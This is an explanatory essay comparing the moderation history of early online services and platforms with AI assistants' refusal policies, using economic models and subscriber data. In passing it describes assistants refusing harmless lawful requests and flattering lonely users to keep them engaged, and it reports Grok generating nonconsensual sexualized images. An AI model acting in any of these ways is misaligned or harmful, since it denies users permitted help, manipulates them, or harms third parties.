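# What the history of web filtering and moderated platforms predicts for restricted AI assistants

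## The two claims and how they can be tested

Since the 1980s, companies that run online services have had to decide what their customers may post, read and build. Some pay staff to remove abusive messages, and others impose almost no rules. Schools and parents add their own restrictions by installing software that blocks parts of the web. The makers of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot face a related decision about which lawful requests their assistants should refuse.

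People who argue about that decision often look to the older services. Some conclude that moderated spaces win mainstream users, and others that open platforms drive innovation. A person can believe both, expecting a cautious assistant to take the mass market while the interesting new uses appear elsewhere. As usually worded, though, the claims are too vague to test, so a few of their terms need defining first.

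- *Moderation* means removing, hiding or screening what users post, by people or by software, under a service's rules.
- A *filter* is software that blocks material before it reaches a particular user, household or institution. Everyone else can still see it.
- A *restricted assistant* is an AI assistant whose provider has it decline a broad range of lawful requests.
- A *permissive assistant* is one that declines little beyond what is illegal.

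Some scholars use "moderation" more broadly. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Virtues of Moderation*, applies it to all the governance that structures participation in a community, which would include chairing a town meeting. The narrower meaning is easier to count. The line between moderation and filtering is also slightly blurred, because platforms now offer filters themselves. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) lists word filters and sensitivity settings that users can adjust on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. Astral Codex Ten's *Moderation Is Different From Censorship* proposes a change that would move a platform across that line. The platform would still remove the same posts but would add a setting, off by default, that lets users see them.

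### The moderation claim

Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research argued in Techdirt's *Moderation Is The Commodity* (2018) that moderation is what platforms have to offer. Anyone could put up a website with no rules, he wrote, but it would probably "become a cesspool of hate and porn, and then be abandoned".

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made a similar bet about assistants in October 2025. He told CNN that he wanted "an AI that you trust your kids to use". Duffy reported in *Microsoft AI CEO* that this ruled out flirtatious or erotic talk, even with adults. Microsoft expected the policy to attract a wider audience. Copilot then had 100 million monthly users, compared with ChatGPT's 800 million, and OpenAI had just announced that it would soon let adults discuss erotica with ChatGPT. The gap in users opened before the two companies' policies on erotic talk diverged,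 so it isn't evidence against Suleyman's bet.

Gillespie compared having some rules with having none, while Suleyman compared a strict product with a slightly looser one. Gillespie's claim could therefore be true even if Suleyman's is false.

Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, built a mathematical model in which one can see when moderation enlarges a community. Each user posts one kind of material and enjoys a certain range of other people's. A post inside that range is worth 1 to the user, and a post outside it costs *b*. The platform's recommendation software hides some of the unwelcome posts and lets through a share λ, between 0 and 1. The user joins, or stays, if the fraction of posts on the platform that fall inside the range is at least

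θ = λ*b* / (1 + λ*b*).

Suppose an unwelcome post takes away three times as much value as a welcome one adds, and the software hides nothing. Then *b* is 3, λ is 1 and the threshold is three quarters. In an invented community of 100 people, 70 post ordinary material and 30 post things the 70 cannot stand. An ordinary member likes what 69 of the other 99 people post, which is a little under 70% and below the threshold, so that member leaves. Each departure lowers the share of welcome posts for the ordinary members who remain, so all 70 eventually leave. If the platform bans the 30 instead, the 70 stay.

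When λ is 0, the threshold is also 0, so everybody stays and banning people only shrinks the community. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much unwelcome material from others each user has to put up with. When Dwork and colleagues added a rival platform to the model, they found that, depending on the population, a large platform could be free to set almost any rules or could be vulnerable whatever rules it chose.

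The moderation claim, in testable form, is that if two services are alike in price, quality and reach, the one that removes or declines more of what most people do not want will sign up and keep more ordinary users. The claim fails if tightening the rules does not raise the numbers who join and stay. It also does not support declining things most people do want.

### The openness claim, and two senses of "open"

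Zittrain's *The Generative Internet* (2006) makes the best-known case for openness. It argues that if the internet and the personal computer had become locked-down products by 1994, many uses that are now central "would never have developed", because the software behind them could not have reached enough people. Generativity, Zittrain's term for the quality at stake, is roughly a system's capacity to produce unplanned change through contributions from a broad, varied public. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* applies the same idea to AI. It says that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify, have "unique value for innovation" because startups can use them without depending on a closed provider.

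Mike Masnick told the story from a user's side in Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026). In the mid-1990s he learned to make web pages by copying and altering the source code of pages he admired. Web design then grew harder, and social media companies offered people ready-made pages under the companies' rules, so amateurs stopped building. He thinks AI coding agents could reverse this. One built him a working video-conferencing system on a Saturday while he spent most of the day putting up a fence. The tools he recommends include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies' leading models are closed, so if he is right, a closed model can still be a good tool for building.

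Openness can mean that users may say or ask what they like, or that anyone may build on the system without permission. The first iPhone was open in the first sense but closed in the second. Its owners could install only Apple's programs, and Zittrain held it up as a dead end for invention. Yet, as Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) noted in *Dr. Generative*, it had a browser with the reach of a desktop computer's, and Apple did not vet the pages people read or wrote there. An open-weight model trained by its developer to decline many requests would be the reverse case, since anyone may build on it but it refuses those requests until somebody modifies it.

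The moderation claim is about what users may say, while Zittrain's argument is about who may build on a system. Barbara van Schewick, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010), named two ingredients of the second kind of openness: a network with a suitable architecture, and enough general-purpose machines on which people can install any program. Neither involves tolerance for offensive speech. A company also doesn't have to give away its own code. Zittrain counted Microsoft Windows as open in this sense because outsiders could write programs for it without asking Microsoft.

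The success of the open internet is therefore weak evidence for permissive assistants. It would be stronger evidence for letting outsiders build on whatever assistant exists. The two senses overlap in one case, when a developer's application keeps running into refusals, where the assistant declines all or part of a request. That developer needs the provider's permission in practice, even if no contract requires it.

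Openness also differs from one part of a system to another. Grimmelmann and Ohm point out that fixing a computer's circuit board at the factory takes a freedom away from its owner, but it made computers cheap and usable enough for far more people to tinker with the software. Anyone testing the openness claim therefore has to say which part of the system is open. One testable version is that systems anyone can build on without permission produce more new uses per user than systems whose owners approve each addition, counting only uses that other people adopt. This claim is false if the systems that require approval produce at least as many such uses per user, or if the uses that spread come mostly from the owners' own staff.

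Commentators who compare today's AI companies with those of the 1990s often make neither claim. In December 2025, John Battelle discussed on Battelle Media the investor Fred Wilson's comparison of OpenAI with Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web until Microsoft used its hold on Windows to take the market. *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape* (Ben-Zur, 2026) returned to the parallel in July. But Battelle attributes Netscape's defeat to distribution and price, and neither Netscape nor Microsoft was deciding what people could say. *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (Makwana, 2026) offered Microsoft's MSN Messenger as a warning. Makwana says it lost to WhatsApp and Apple's messaging service once people moved to mobile phones, but Apple's service was hardly more open than MSN Messenger.

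Writers also compare AI assistants to America Online, the subscription service through which many Americans first went online. *AI: OpenAI's 'AOL Moment'*, by Parekh, compares AOL and ChatGPT as brands, since AOL was the internet to its users and ChatGPT is AI to many of its own. Battelle's comparison is closer to the openness claim. He suggested that OpenAI, Claude and Gemini may be the equivalents of AOL and its competitors, which were engrossing but connected badly with everything outside them. He complained that an assistant could not buy something for a user, largely because sites such as Amazon blocked such agents. This is again about openness to builders, and those sites would block a permissive assistant too.

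### Four things to count

The claims become testable when they turn into questions about numbers.

The number of accounts is a start, but who signs up matters more, because the moderation claim concerns ordinary users and a service can grow by attracting people who want what its rivals ban. When a setting or product is offered to a known group, the useful figure is take-up, the share of that group who use it. Parents also choose assistants for their children, and employers for their staff, and what they want from an assistant can differ a good deal from what the users want.

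Messages sent, hours spent and the share of users still active months later measure how much people use a service after they sign up. All three can change differently from the number of sign-ups. A forum that expels its most prolific members may get fewer posts overall while each remaining member posts more.

When a service forbids something, people may drop the activity, find a way around the rule, or carry on somewhere else, which is displacement. Dwork and colleagues cite research finding that users banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab, a platform with looser rules, while communities that were removed from Reddit and YouTube seem to have shrunk overall. Both findings can be true, so one has to measure how many people move as well as what they do afterwards.

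Where people invent new uses is the hardest of the four to measure. Somebody has to decide what counts as new, then trace separately where it began and where it caught on. A use might begin among hobbyists with an open-weight model and reach the public through a restricted assistant a year later. In that case the openness claim would be right about invention, but the restricted provider would get most of the customers.

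### What each kind of evidence is good for

Histories are good at establishing the order of events and refuting claims that something "always" or "never" happens. One lively, lasting service without moderation would refute the claim that unmoderated services always die. Causes are harder to establish, because prices, software and connection speeds were changing at the same time as the rules. AOL is the usual example. Lillington, in *We often don't notice the walls around our pretty internet playgrounds*, recalls that it grew from 200,000 subscribers to 25 million in a decade while keeping them in a filtered, simplified world. When it declined, she and others took this as the victory of the open web, but closed platforms then multiplied. Supporters of moderation can cite AOL's rise and supporters of openness can cite its decline, but the sequence of events alone can't establish which side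 is right about the cause.

Surveys are the main way to learn who uses a service and what reasons they give, since company logs record neither well. But people can tell an interviewer they want a safer product without giving anything up to get it. They also misremember how much they use things, and those who quit in disgust are hard to find.

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different rules. If half of a forum's new visitors see a strict set of rules and go on to post more than the other half, the rules are very likely the reason. Experiments isolate causes better than any other method on this list, but most run for weeks on a single site. They are also poor at detecting network effects, the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it, because those build over years and across the whole membership. Within one community, the groups also affect each other,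 because changing how some people post changes what the rest of the forum reads.

A natural experiment relies on an event that the researcher did not arrange. For example, a platform bans a group on a known date, and the researcher compares its members with similar people the ban did not affect. This method captures real behavior at full scale, including people leaving the platform. The comparison is the weak point because platforms do not choose their targets at random. They tend to act on groups that are growing fast or are already in the news, and such groups might have changed without a ban. Members who leave also often take new names elsewhere and drop out of the data.

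Case reports, which are accounts of a single product or company by journalists or the firm itself, are often the only evidence available for recent AI products. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, shows their value and their limits. Anthropic's executives told him that safety sells, and a Salesforce manager said that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company toward Claude because they thought it more secure. Kahn also wrote that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their tasks better, especially coding, and that a partnership with Amazon had helped. "Safety" in these conversations included following instructions and not making things up, which have little to do with declining requests. Readers can't work out from such an account how many contracts Claude's refusals won or lost.

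Comparing two cases gives better evidence than looking at one, especially if they share something important. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times let readers edit an editorial on the Iraq War, using Wikipedia's software. The experiment started on a Friday, and by Sunday vandals had filled the page with obscenities and pornography. Grimmelmann attributes the difference in outcomes to moderation, which Wikipedia had and the newspaper lacked. He may well be right, and the software can't explain the difference because both sites used it. But the difference could also be due to the subject, which was about as inflammatory as any in 2005, or to the several years Wikipedia had had to gather committed editors.

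The most common mistake is to reason from famous survivors. Dwork and colleagues describe some form of moderation as nearly universal on social media, so we should expect the largest services to moderate. But if 95 of every 100 successful services moderated, and 95 of every 100 failed ones did too, moderation would not predict success. The comparison needs data on failures, and small services that closed early left few records. Academic work has not filled this gap. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* describes a field that follows high-profile incidents and looks almost exclusively at the largest American platforms. Famous failures mislead in the same way, because a writer who starts with MSN Messenger and Yahoo leaves out every early leader that kept its lead. A single service that changed its rules while little else about it changed is better evidence than a long list of successes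 or failures, because its own users before the change provide the comparison.

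## Why platforms moderate, and which reasons apply to an assistant

Social networks have always had rules about content. Bocconi University's *Toxicity threshold* cites an archived copy of SixDegrees, an early social network, whose 1998 terms of service already looked much like those of its successors. Friendster's 2003 terms forbade promoting hatred or false information. This was before advertisers boycotted social networks or governments fined them, so the companies presumably had some other reason for their rules.

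The economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán, who gives the Friendster example in an article for ProMarket, thinks platforms moderate mainly to keep their users, who stay longer and see more ads when other people's posts aren't driving them away. He argues that fear of regulators can't explain much, because moderation is expensive and the penalties have been small. Facebook had paid only 2 million euros in fines under Germany's law against online hate speech. Advertisers care about what appears near their ads, but he thinks a platform could satisfy them in other ways.

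### Moderation as a choice of quality

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, turned this idea into a model with two types of user. Acceptable users post nothing that breaks the rules, while hateful users post material that the platform removes with a probability *c* that it chooses.

Users pay no money, but they watch *p* minutes of advertising for each minute of content. If a minute of a user's time is worth *w*, then *t* minutes of content take up time worth *tw*(1 + *p*). The platform can set a different *p* for each type of user. It earns a fixed price for every minute of ads that people watch, and it pays for moderation.

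How much users value the service depends on what others post there. Acceptable users may dislike hateful posts, while hateful users may enjoy provoking people and resent losing their posts. Raising *c* therefore changes how much advertising each group will tolerate before spending less time there. The platform does best by tightening moderation until the extra advertising revenue just covers the extra cost.

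Suppose acceptable users spend 1,000 hours a day on a site and hateful users spend 100. Slightly stricter removal makes the acceptable users willing to watch one more minute of ads per hour, and the hateful users three minutes fewer. The site gains 1,000 minutes of ad viewing and loses 300. It should tighten its rules if it can sell the net gain of 700 minutes for more than the extra removals cost.

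Because moderation always costs something, it can only be profitable if it makes at least one type of user more active, as it did for the targets of hateful tweets in Jiménez-Durán's field experiments. This is why he calls it a choice of quality. Similarly, a restaurant that asks noisy tables to be quieter may lose those diners, but it hopes the others will stay longer.

The most profitable level of moderation may not be the best for users. A platform considers the people whose use would change with its moderation, whereas a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would also consider those who would stay regardless. Jiménez-Durán shows that the platform can moderate more or less strictly than the planner would.

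He also uses the model to discount advertisers as a reason for moderation. In the model, a platform can reduce hateful posting without removing anything, by showing hateful users so many ads that they spend less time there. But advertisers might not be reassured by a plan to show hateful users more ads.

### What advertising and subscriptions change

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, asked whether who pays for a platform affects how it moderates. In their model, users are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. The model assumes that everyone agrees on which posts are more extreme, so it suits graphic violence or slurs better than party politics.

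A user at point *x* gets α*x* from posting, which means that extreme users enjoy posting most. Reading is worth *v*, minus a penalty for every post more extreme than the user's own. Milder posts bother nobody. The platform chooses a cut-off *y* and removes everything above it, and people whose posts would disappear don't join. If everyone between *x* and *y* joins, a user at *x* gets

α*x* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2.

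People join if this is at least zero or, on a subscription service, at least the fee.

In one of their illustrations, Liu and colleagues use *v* = 0.25 and α = 0.2. With no moderation, only users above about 0.53 join, which is 47% of the population, because milder users can't stand what they would have to read. A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible, and its best cut-off is the square root of 2*v*, or about 0.71. With that cut-off, the platform loses the most extreme 29% of the population and the other 71% join.

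A subscription service with the same potential users does best with a cut-off of about 0.41. It charges 0.17, and 41% of the population joins. Without moderation it would charge about 0.21, and only 22% would join. It removes more posts than the advertising platform because it sets its fee and its rules together, and stricter rules make the milder users willing to pay.

However, the subscription service is less likely to moderate at all. The fee alone keeps out the mildest users, who get the least from posting, and those who remain are extreme enough to mind each other less. With *v* at 0.25, the advertising platform moderates whenever α is below about 0.71, and the subscription service only when α is below about 0.32. In the model, subscription services therefore tend either to moderate most strictly or to host the most extreme content.

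As a rough check, Liu and colleagues collected the published policies and revenue models of 103 social media platforms and hired people to grade how restrictive the policies were. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the others, those that sold advertising tended to have less restrictive rules. The pattern fits the model, but two platforms is a very small sample, and written policies don't show how strictly companies enforce them.

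In both models, moderation can enlarge a service only because it changes what users read from one another. Liu and colleagues find that a platform moderates only if its users care enough about reading others' posts compared with publishing their own. Someone using an assistant alone reads no other users' posts. Without the penalty for reading unwelcome posts, everyone joins a free service, and each removal can only lose users. The same happens in Dwork and colleagues' model when the software hides every unwelcome post. In Jiménez-Durán's model, too, acceptable users gain nothing from stricter rules if they never encounter hateful users' material, so the provider spends money on moderation that only annoys the hateful users.

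### An invented example

A hypothetical forum has 100 possible users. Eighty dislike offensive posts, and the other 20 want material that a stricter forum would forbid.

If the forum has no moderation, a quarter of the 80 leave and all of the 20 stay, so it keeps 80 users. If it moderates, all of the 80 stay but half of the 20 leave, so it keeps 90. The moderated forum is larger, as the moderation claim predicts.

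If the same 100 people use a private assistant instead, the 80 never see what the 20 ask for, so they have no reason to leave the open version, which keeps all 100. The restricted version still loses half of the 20 and has 90.

The forum's advantage has become a disadvantage for the assistant, although nobody's tastes have changed. The example also favors the restricted assistant by assuming that it refuses only the 20. In practice it will sometimes refuse a harmless request from one of the 80, perhaps a nurse asking about overdoses. Forums make such errors too, and Liu and colleagues found that a platform may rationally accept many of them to keep extreme posters away. They also found that a platform funded by advertising can profit from moderation software that misses some extreme posts, since some of the extreme users then stay. When a private assistant answers a forbidden request, no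 other user is offended, but a mistaken refusal annoys the person who asked. A provider concerned only with user numbers should therefore worry much more about mistaken refusals.

An assistant that answers a question about soup with a sexual joke will lose customers, because ordinary users won't put up with offensive material they didn't ask for. But an assistant can be polite by default and still tell a sexual joke to someone who asks for one.

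### Other reasons to restrict

If restricting an assistant doesn't protect its users from each other's material, the restrictions need another justification. Some of the remaining reasons are weaker for an assistant than for a social network, but others are much stronger.

Pressure from advertisers looks like the weakest reason for an assistant to moderate, at least for now. On a social network, a brand may worry about appearing beside a stranger's slur. In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Madio and Quinn (2025) modeled a platform that moderates because unsafe content puts its advertisers' reputations at risk, and found conditions under which it still wouldn't moderate. An assistant can avoid that risk more easily by giving the answer without an ad. When OpenAI began showing ads to adult users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers in February 2026, it kept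 them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, which ChatGPT still discusses, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Some advertisers can also list phrases they don't want their ads to appear near, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

This has not kept advertisers away. By late August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by October OpenAI counted more than 100,000 advertisers. A sponsor could still refuse to be associated with an assistant notorious for what it would write, even if the sponsor's own ads appeared only beside harmless answers, such as recipes. But many assistants don't depend on sponsors, and fewer may in future. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), which models AI systems that answer questions directly, finds that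 better rivals push a provider toward ad-free answers and subscriptions.

App stores and payment firms have about as much power over an assistant as over a social network. In January 2026, Apple privately threatened to remove Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, because it was producing sexualized fake images of real people without their consent. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and accepted a later one. The senators who had asked for Grok's removal described the images as likely illegal (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Even a permissive assistant declines illegal requests, so Apple's threat is little evidence on whether an assistant should refuse lawful ones.

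Payment firms have gone further. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI models and generate images, lost its card processor, and its users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships. 404 Media had repeatedly shown people using the site to make sexual images of others without consent (*Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card Processor*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, then restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities, and blamed pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Much pornography is lawful, so this pressure led a permissive service to restrict legal material. Losing a card processor may hurt an assistant that sells subscriptions more than a forum that sells ads, since the forum doesn't charge its readers. Attorneys General Coleman of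 Kentucky and Campbell of Massachusetts have also written to payment platforms, urging them to take sexual deepfakes seriously.

Liability is probably a stronger reason to restrict an assistant than to moderate a platform. In the United States, Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but this protection applies only when someone else wrote the material. An assistant's provider trained and runs the system that wrote the answer, so it would find it much harder to argue that it was only the host. People have already sued over what chatbots told them. Liability gives a provider reason to be careful where an answer might lead to an injury or a false accusation, but little reason to decline a request for a rude limerick.

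Business customers also matter more to assistant providers. OpenAI sells subscriptions to consumers, products to large companies and access to developers, who pay by usage. A bank that puts an assistant on its website has to answer to its own customers for what the assistant writes, and won't want it to write erotica. Most forums have no customers in that position. Such concerns could be part of why Salesforce's clients thought Claude more secure. But the bank only needs restrictions on its own copy, and a provider can sell it those without imposing them on everyone else. Some businesses want fewer refusals, such as a security firm that breaks into its clients' networks with their permission and has to ask for things that sound criminal.

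Minors raise a similar issue. On a public forum, children and adults read the same thread, so protecting the children means restricting the adults too. An assistant can apply different rules to different accounts. OpenAI already withholds ads from users it identifies as under 18, and it identifies them partly by predicting age from behavior and account details. If such predictions are accurate enough, protecting children is a strong reason to restrict their accounts but a weak reason to restrict everyone's. If they aren't, a provider must either accept some mistakes or treat adults like children. Copilot's ban on erotic talk makes more sense if the predictions aren't accurate enough, or if parents prefer a product that doesn't offer such talk to anyone.

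Whether harm to users gives a provider a reason to moderate depends on how the provider makes its money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, argue that an ad-funded platform can profit from content that harms its users if it keeps them there longer. Subscriptions remove this incentive because harmful content lowers what people are willing to pay. The subscription result assumes no network effects, and it changes when an appendix to the paper adds them. Assistants have weaker network effects than social media, so the model without them may fit assistants better. In that case, an assistant that flatters a lonely user for hours would be profitable if funded by ads but less so if funded by subscriptions, provided the user noticed the harm.

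*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models social media platforms where some users ignore the harm that content does to them. In the model, people leaving a dominant platform can lead platforms to show more harmful content. These results may not apply to chatbots, but they are a reason to doubt that competition alone will make providers protect their users from themselves.

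Harm to third parties is clearly a stronger concern with an assistant than with a platform. Jiménez-Durán says that profitable moderation can also be good for society only if the effects outside the platform are small. For an assistant they often won't be, because much of what people ask it for is meant for use somewhere else. A fake nude harms the person in the picture, and a working scam email harms whoever receives it. Neither victim is a customer, so the harm doesn't directly reduce the provider's sales. Victims can affect its income only through courts, legislatures, app stores and payment firms, so a government may have strong grounds for demanding restrictions even if they would attract no users.

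### Network effects and switching

The main version of Liu and colleagues' model leaves out network effects. In a version with strong network effects, moderation is less likely, because each person it drives away makes the service worse for those who remain. But network effects also make people slower to leave. A network that already has everyone's friends can impose unpopular rules and lose few people, since leaving means losing touch.

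Assistants mostly lack both effects. Someone who uses ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet gains very little when a neighbor starts using it too. Users benefit indirectly from an assistant's popularity, which attracts developers and earns money for better models, but one user's departure doesn't noticeably harm the others. And a user who is refused can open another assistant in a second browser tab without giving up the first.

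The invented example counts only users, so it misses this last possibility. Many of the 20 might keep their accounts, using the restricted assistant for work and taking some other requests to a permissive one. The restricted provider would then lose conversations, and perhaps a subscription fee, but still report 100 users. A permissive assistant can also survive with few users if somebody pays for the model. Unlike a forum, which is dull with few members, it can work just as well as an assistant with a billion users.

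Businesses find it harder to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a company that builds an application on one developer's model and learns, as people use it, how to adapt that model more cheaply. Some of that knowledge doesn't carry over to a rival model, so the company has a reason to stay. Such a business might tolerate a fair number of refusals before switching. Individuals may face a milder version of this problem, because ChatGPT keeps memories of past chats that a new assistant would lack. It is unclear how many refusals people would tolerate to keep those memories.

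Network effects also make this history a doubtful guide. Some of the old services were large because people's friends and customers used them, and their rules may have had little to do with it. An assistant's provider can't count on network effects to keep its users if it misjudges its rules.

### How private is an assistant?

The comparison so far has treated conversations with an assistant as private, but people often publish what assistants make for them. Grok is the extreme case because it belongs to the same company as the social network X, and its images appeared there publicly right away. Senator Ossoff's office's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites a New York Times report of estimates that Grok had put millions of sexualized images on X within days. For people who used X, this was the old problem of other users' posts, so the forum half of the invented example applies to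 them, as it does to any assistant that posts its answers in public.

Other assistants' output usually ends up on a service that someone else runs and may moderate. A reader who finds an ugly picture there is likely to blame the person who posted it, or the site, before asking which assistant made it. So part of the case for moderation applies again when output is published, but mostly to companies that own both the assistant and the site where people see its output.

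Someone who has never seen an assistant give an offensive answer may read about one in the news and decide that the product isn't for them or their children. People can badly misjudge a service, even one they use. Twitter users surveyed by Jiménez-Durán typically guessed that a third of all tweets were hateful, when the real figure was under 1%. A handful of widely reported failures could therefore do an assistant real damage.

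In the invented example, the open assistant starts with 10 more users than the restricted one, so it keeps its lead unless more than 10 of its 80 users, or one in eight, leave because of its reputation. A bad enough scandal could drive away that many. But a permissive assistant could avoid scandals like Grok's without a broad policy of refusal, by declining the kind of material that caused them and still answering nearly everything else.

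A restricted provider also has trouble getting credit for its caution. *Toxicity threshold* suggests, as a guess for future research to confirm, that a platform may benefit from allowing some toxic content and visibly punishing some of it. Forum members can see that a moderator has removed a post, but the only person who sees an assistant's refusal is the one who wanted the answer. To win over the other 80, the provider has to tell them about its rules, as Microsoft has done with Copilot.

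## Prodigy, CompuServe and America Online

At the start of the 1990s, Americans with a home computer and a modem could subscribe to several commercial online services. Subscribers dialed into each service's own computers for news, games, shopping, email and discussion boards, but at first had little or no access to the wider internet. Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears, had staff read public messages before they appeared. CompuServe, owned by the tax preparer H&R Block, left much of the running of its forums to outside contractors and volunteers. America Online (AOL) supervised its public chat rooms and mostly left the private ones alone.

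The three companies sold similar services in the same country in the same years, so they make a better comparison than most in this history. But they also differed in price, software and marketing, and any of those could explain which company won.

### Prodigy's editors

Prodigy's managers thought of it as a place to shop. Members in 1991 paid $12.95 a month for unlimited use of everything except email, and saw advertisements on almost every screen. The company expected purchases to help fund the flat-fee service.

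The journalist Adam Gaffin reported in *Prodigy* (1991) that several dozen editors screened every message meant for Prodigy's public boards. A message could wait up to 40 hours, and some never appeared. Software first scanned each message for objectionable words. Botany enthusiasts complained that they couldn't discuss pussywillows, and dog owners couldn't write "bitch". Coin and stamp collectors couldn't post lists of things to swap, because Prodigy counted that as commerce.

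In the best-known story, Prodigy rejected a collector's message saying that he was looking for a particular Roosevelt dime. When he called to ask why, a representative told him that he had broken the rule against mentioning another user, and that Roosevelt Dime was a halfback for the Chicago Bears. Gaffin heard this from Herb Rothman, who was leading a protest against the company, so it may be exaggerated. Rothman also said that rejected messages often got through if he resubmitted them a few times. If that's right, the editors were applying their rules inconsistently as well as strictly.

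In *Censoring the fun out of Prodigy?* (1991), the novelist Orson Scott Card estimated that Prodigy rejected almost 8% of messages. He based this on a Prodigy employee's proud report that more than 26,000 messages had gone up, out of more than 28,000. If rejections fell at random at that rate, someone who submitted a dozen messages would have about a 63% chance of losing at least one.

Card liked having someone clear private chatter off the public boards, because he wasted less time reading it. But he objected when the editors deleted a game in which members wrote three-word and twelve-word stories. The editors' reason was that the writing board was not for original literature. Card warned that the wittiest members would leave.

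Prodigy's spokesman, Brian Ek, compared the service to a family newspaper, which decides what is fit to print. He pointed out that children could read every board because Prodigy had no restricted areas. According to Kara Swisher's *aol.com* (1998), a history of America Online, Prodigy did once open restricted boards called "Frank Discussions" and used credit card checks to keep minors out. IBM and Sears found the idea too racy, and the boards closed within two months. Some members were happy with the result. One wrote to congratulate Prodigy and asked why the protesters subscribed if they disliked it so much.

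### From public boards to private email

Federal law barred Prodigy from reading its members' private email, so people who wanted unedited conversation moved to email. Rothman started a weekly newsletter for collectors, which grew to 1,500 readers. Solon Owens had used a mental-health board to discuss his progress in a 12-step program. Prodigy eliminated the whole board in December 1989 after a heated argument between gay members and religious fundamentalists. Owens then set up a mailing list that eventually reached 120 people.

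This displacement happened inside a single service, and Prodigy paid for the extra email. Rothman's newsletter would have been one message on a public board, but as email it was 1,500. Prodigy found that a fifth of its users were sending 90% of the mail, and that the volume was growing by 20% a month. In September 1990 it announced a charge of 25 cents for every message beyond 30 a month per household. At that rate, each issue of the newsletter would have cost Rothman about $370.

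The protesters who followed were angry about both the price and the editors. Gaffin (1990) reported in *Prodigy Pulls Plug on Electronic Mail Service For Some* that the organizers claimed the backing of nearly 19,000 users. Prodigy accused the leaders of harassing members and advertisers and closed their accounts. One of them, Henry Niman, found out when he tried to pay his bills through Prodigy's banking service, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Network Users Attempt a Mutiny*. Prodigy later invited 13 people back if they followed new rules, one of which barred members from emailing advertisers about anything except orders and products.

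General Electric's rival service, GEnie, rarely deleted messages. It picked up several thousand unhappy Prodigy users and opened a forum for "Prodigy Refugees". But GEnie had also introduced a flat rate for nights and weekends, which covered email, just as Prodigy was announcing its charges. Nobody can say how many people switched because of Prodigy's editors and how many because of its charges. Owens, who moved to GEnie, had both reasons, since he had lost his board to the editors and then couldn't afford to write to his list.

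Prodigy had 650,000 subscribers in December 1990, when The Christian Science Monitor called it the fastest-growing computer network in the United States. If 5,000 of them left for GEnie, that was less than 1%. By October 1992 Prodigy claimed 1.75 million, according to a company history, *Prodigy Communications Corporation*. Gary Arlen, who wrote a newsletter about online services, called the protest "a tempest in a teapot", and the membership figures support him. The people who left may have been unusually active, as Card feared, but no count of their posts survives to test that.

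CompuServe's forums worked more like GEnie's. Their managers could delete messages, but nobody had to approve them in advance. CompuServe still presented its supervision as a benefit. One of its vice-presidents told the technology writer Simson Garfinkel to spend a night on Internet Relay Chat, an open chat system, and then compare the conversation with CompuServe's.

### Who was ahead, and when

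Subscriber counts from this period are unreliable because the companies issued unaudited figures, and Prodigy allowed up to six people on one household account. *America Online Inc* (Stohr, Viswanathan and White, 1999) puts Prodigy first in July 1994, with about 2 million customers. A trade newsletter gave it only 1.2 million at the end of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On-Line Computer Services Had Another Boom Year, Survey Says* (1995). The larger figure probably counts people and the smaller one households, since Prodigy is unlikely to have lost 800,000 customers in five months. In *Savetz On-Line*, Savetz passed on the same newsletter's figures for March 1995 and was annoyed that all three companies claimed to be the biggest.

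| Date | Prodigy | CompuServe | America Online | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | 650,000 | – | – | The Christian Science Monitor |
| December 1991 | – | – | about 150,000 | Swisher |
| October 1992 | 1.75 million | – | – | *Prodigy Communications Corporation* |
| July 1994 | about 2 million | 1.7 million | 900,000 | Stohr and colleagues |
| End of 1994 | 1.2 million | 2.45 million | over 1.5 million | Los Angeles Times |
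| March 1995 | 1.3 million | 2.7 million | about 2 million | Savetz |
| December 1995 | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 4 million | Garfinkel |
| Mid-1996 | – | – | over 5 million | Stohr and colleagues |

On these figures, AOL passed Prodigy around the second half of 1994 and CompuServe during 1995. In 1995 AOL gained about 2.5 million members, while CompuServe lost about 250,000 and Prodigy gained 200,000. These net figures leave out some switching between services, but most of AOL's new members must have come from elsewhere. A Times Mirror Center survey found that the number of Americans subscribing to an online service rose from 5 million in the winter of 1994 to nearly 12 million by June 1995.

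AOL won mainly by signing up newcomers. People choosing their first online service had never had a message rejected by a Prodigy editor, though they might have heard a friend complain about it.

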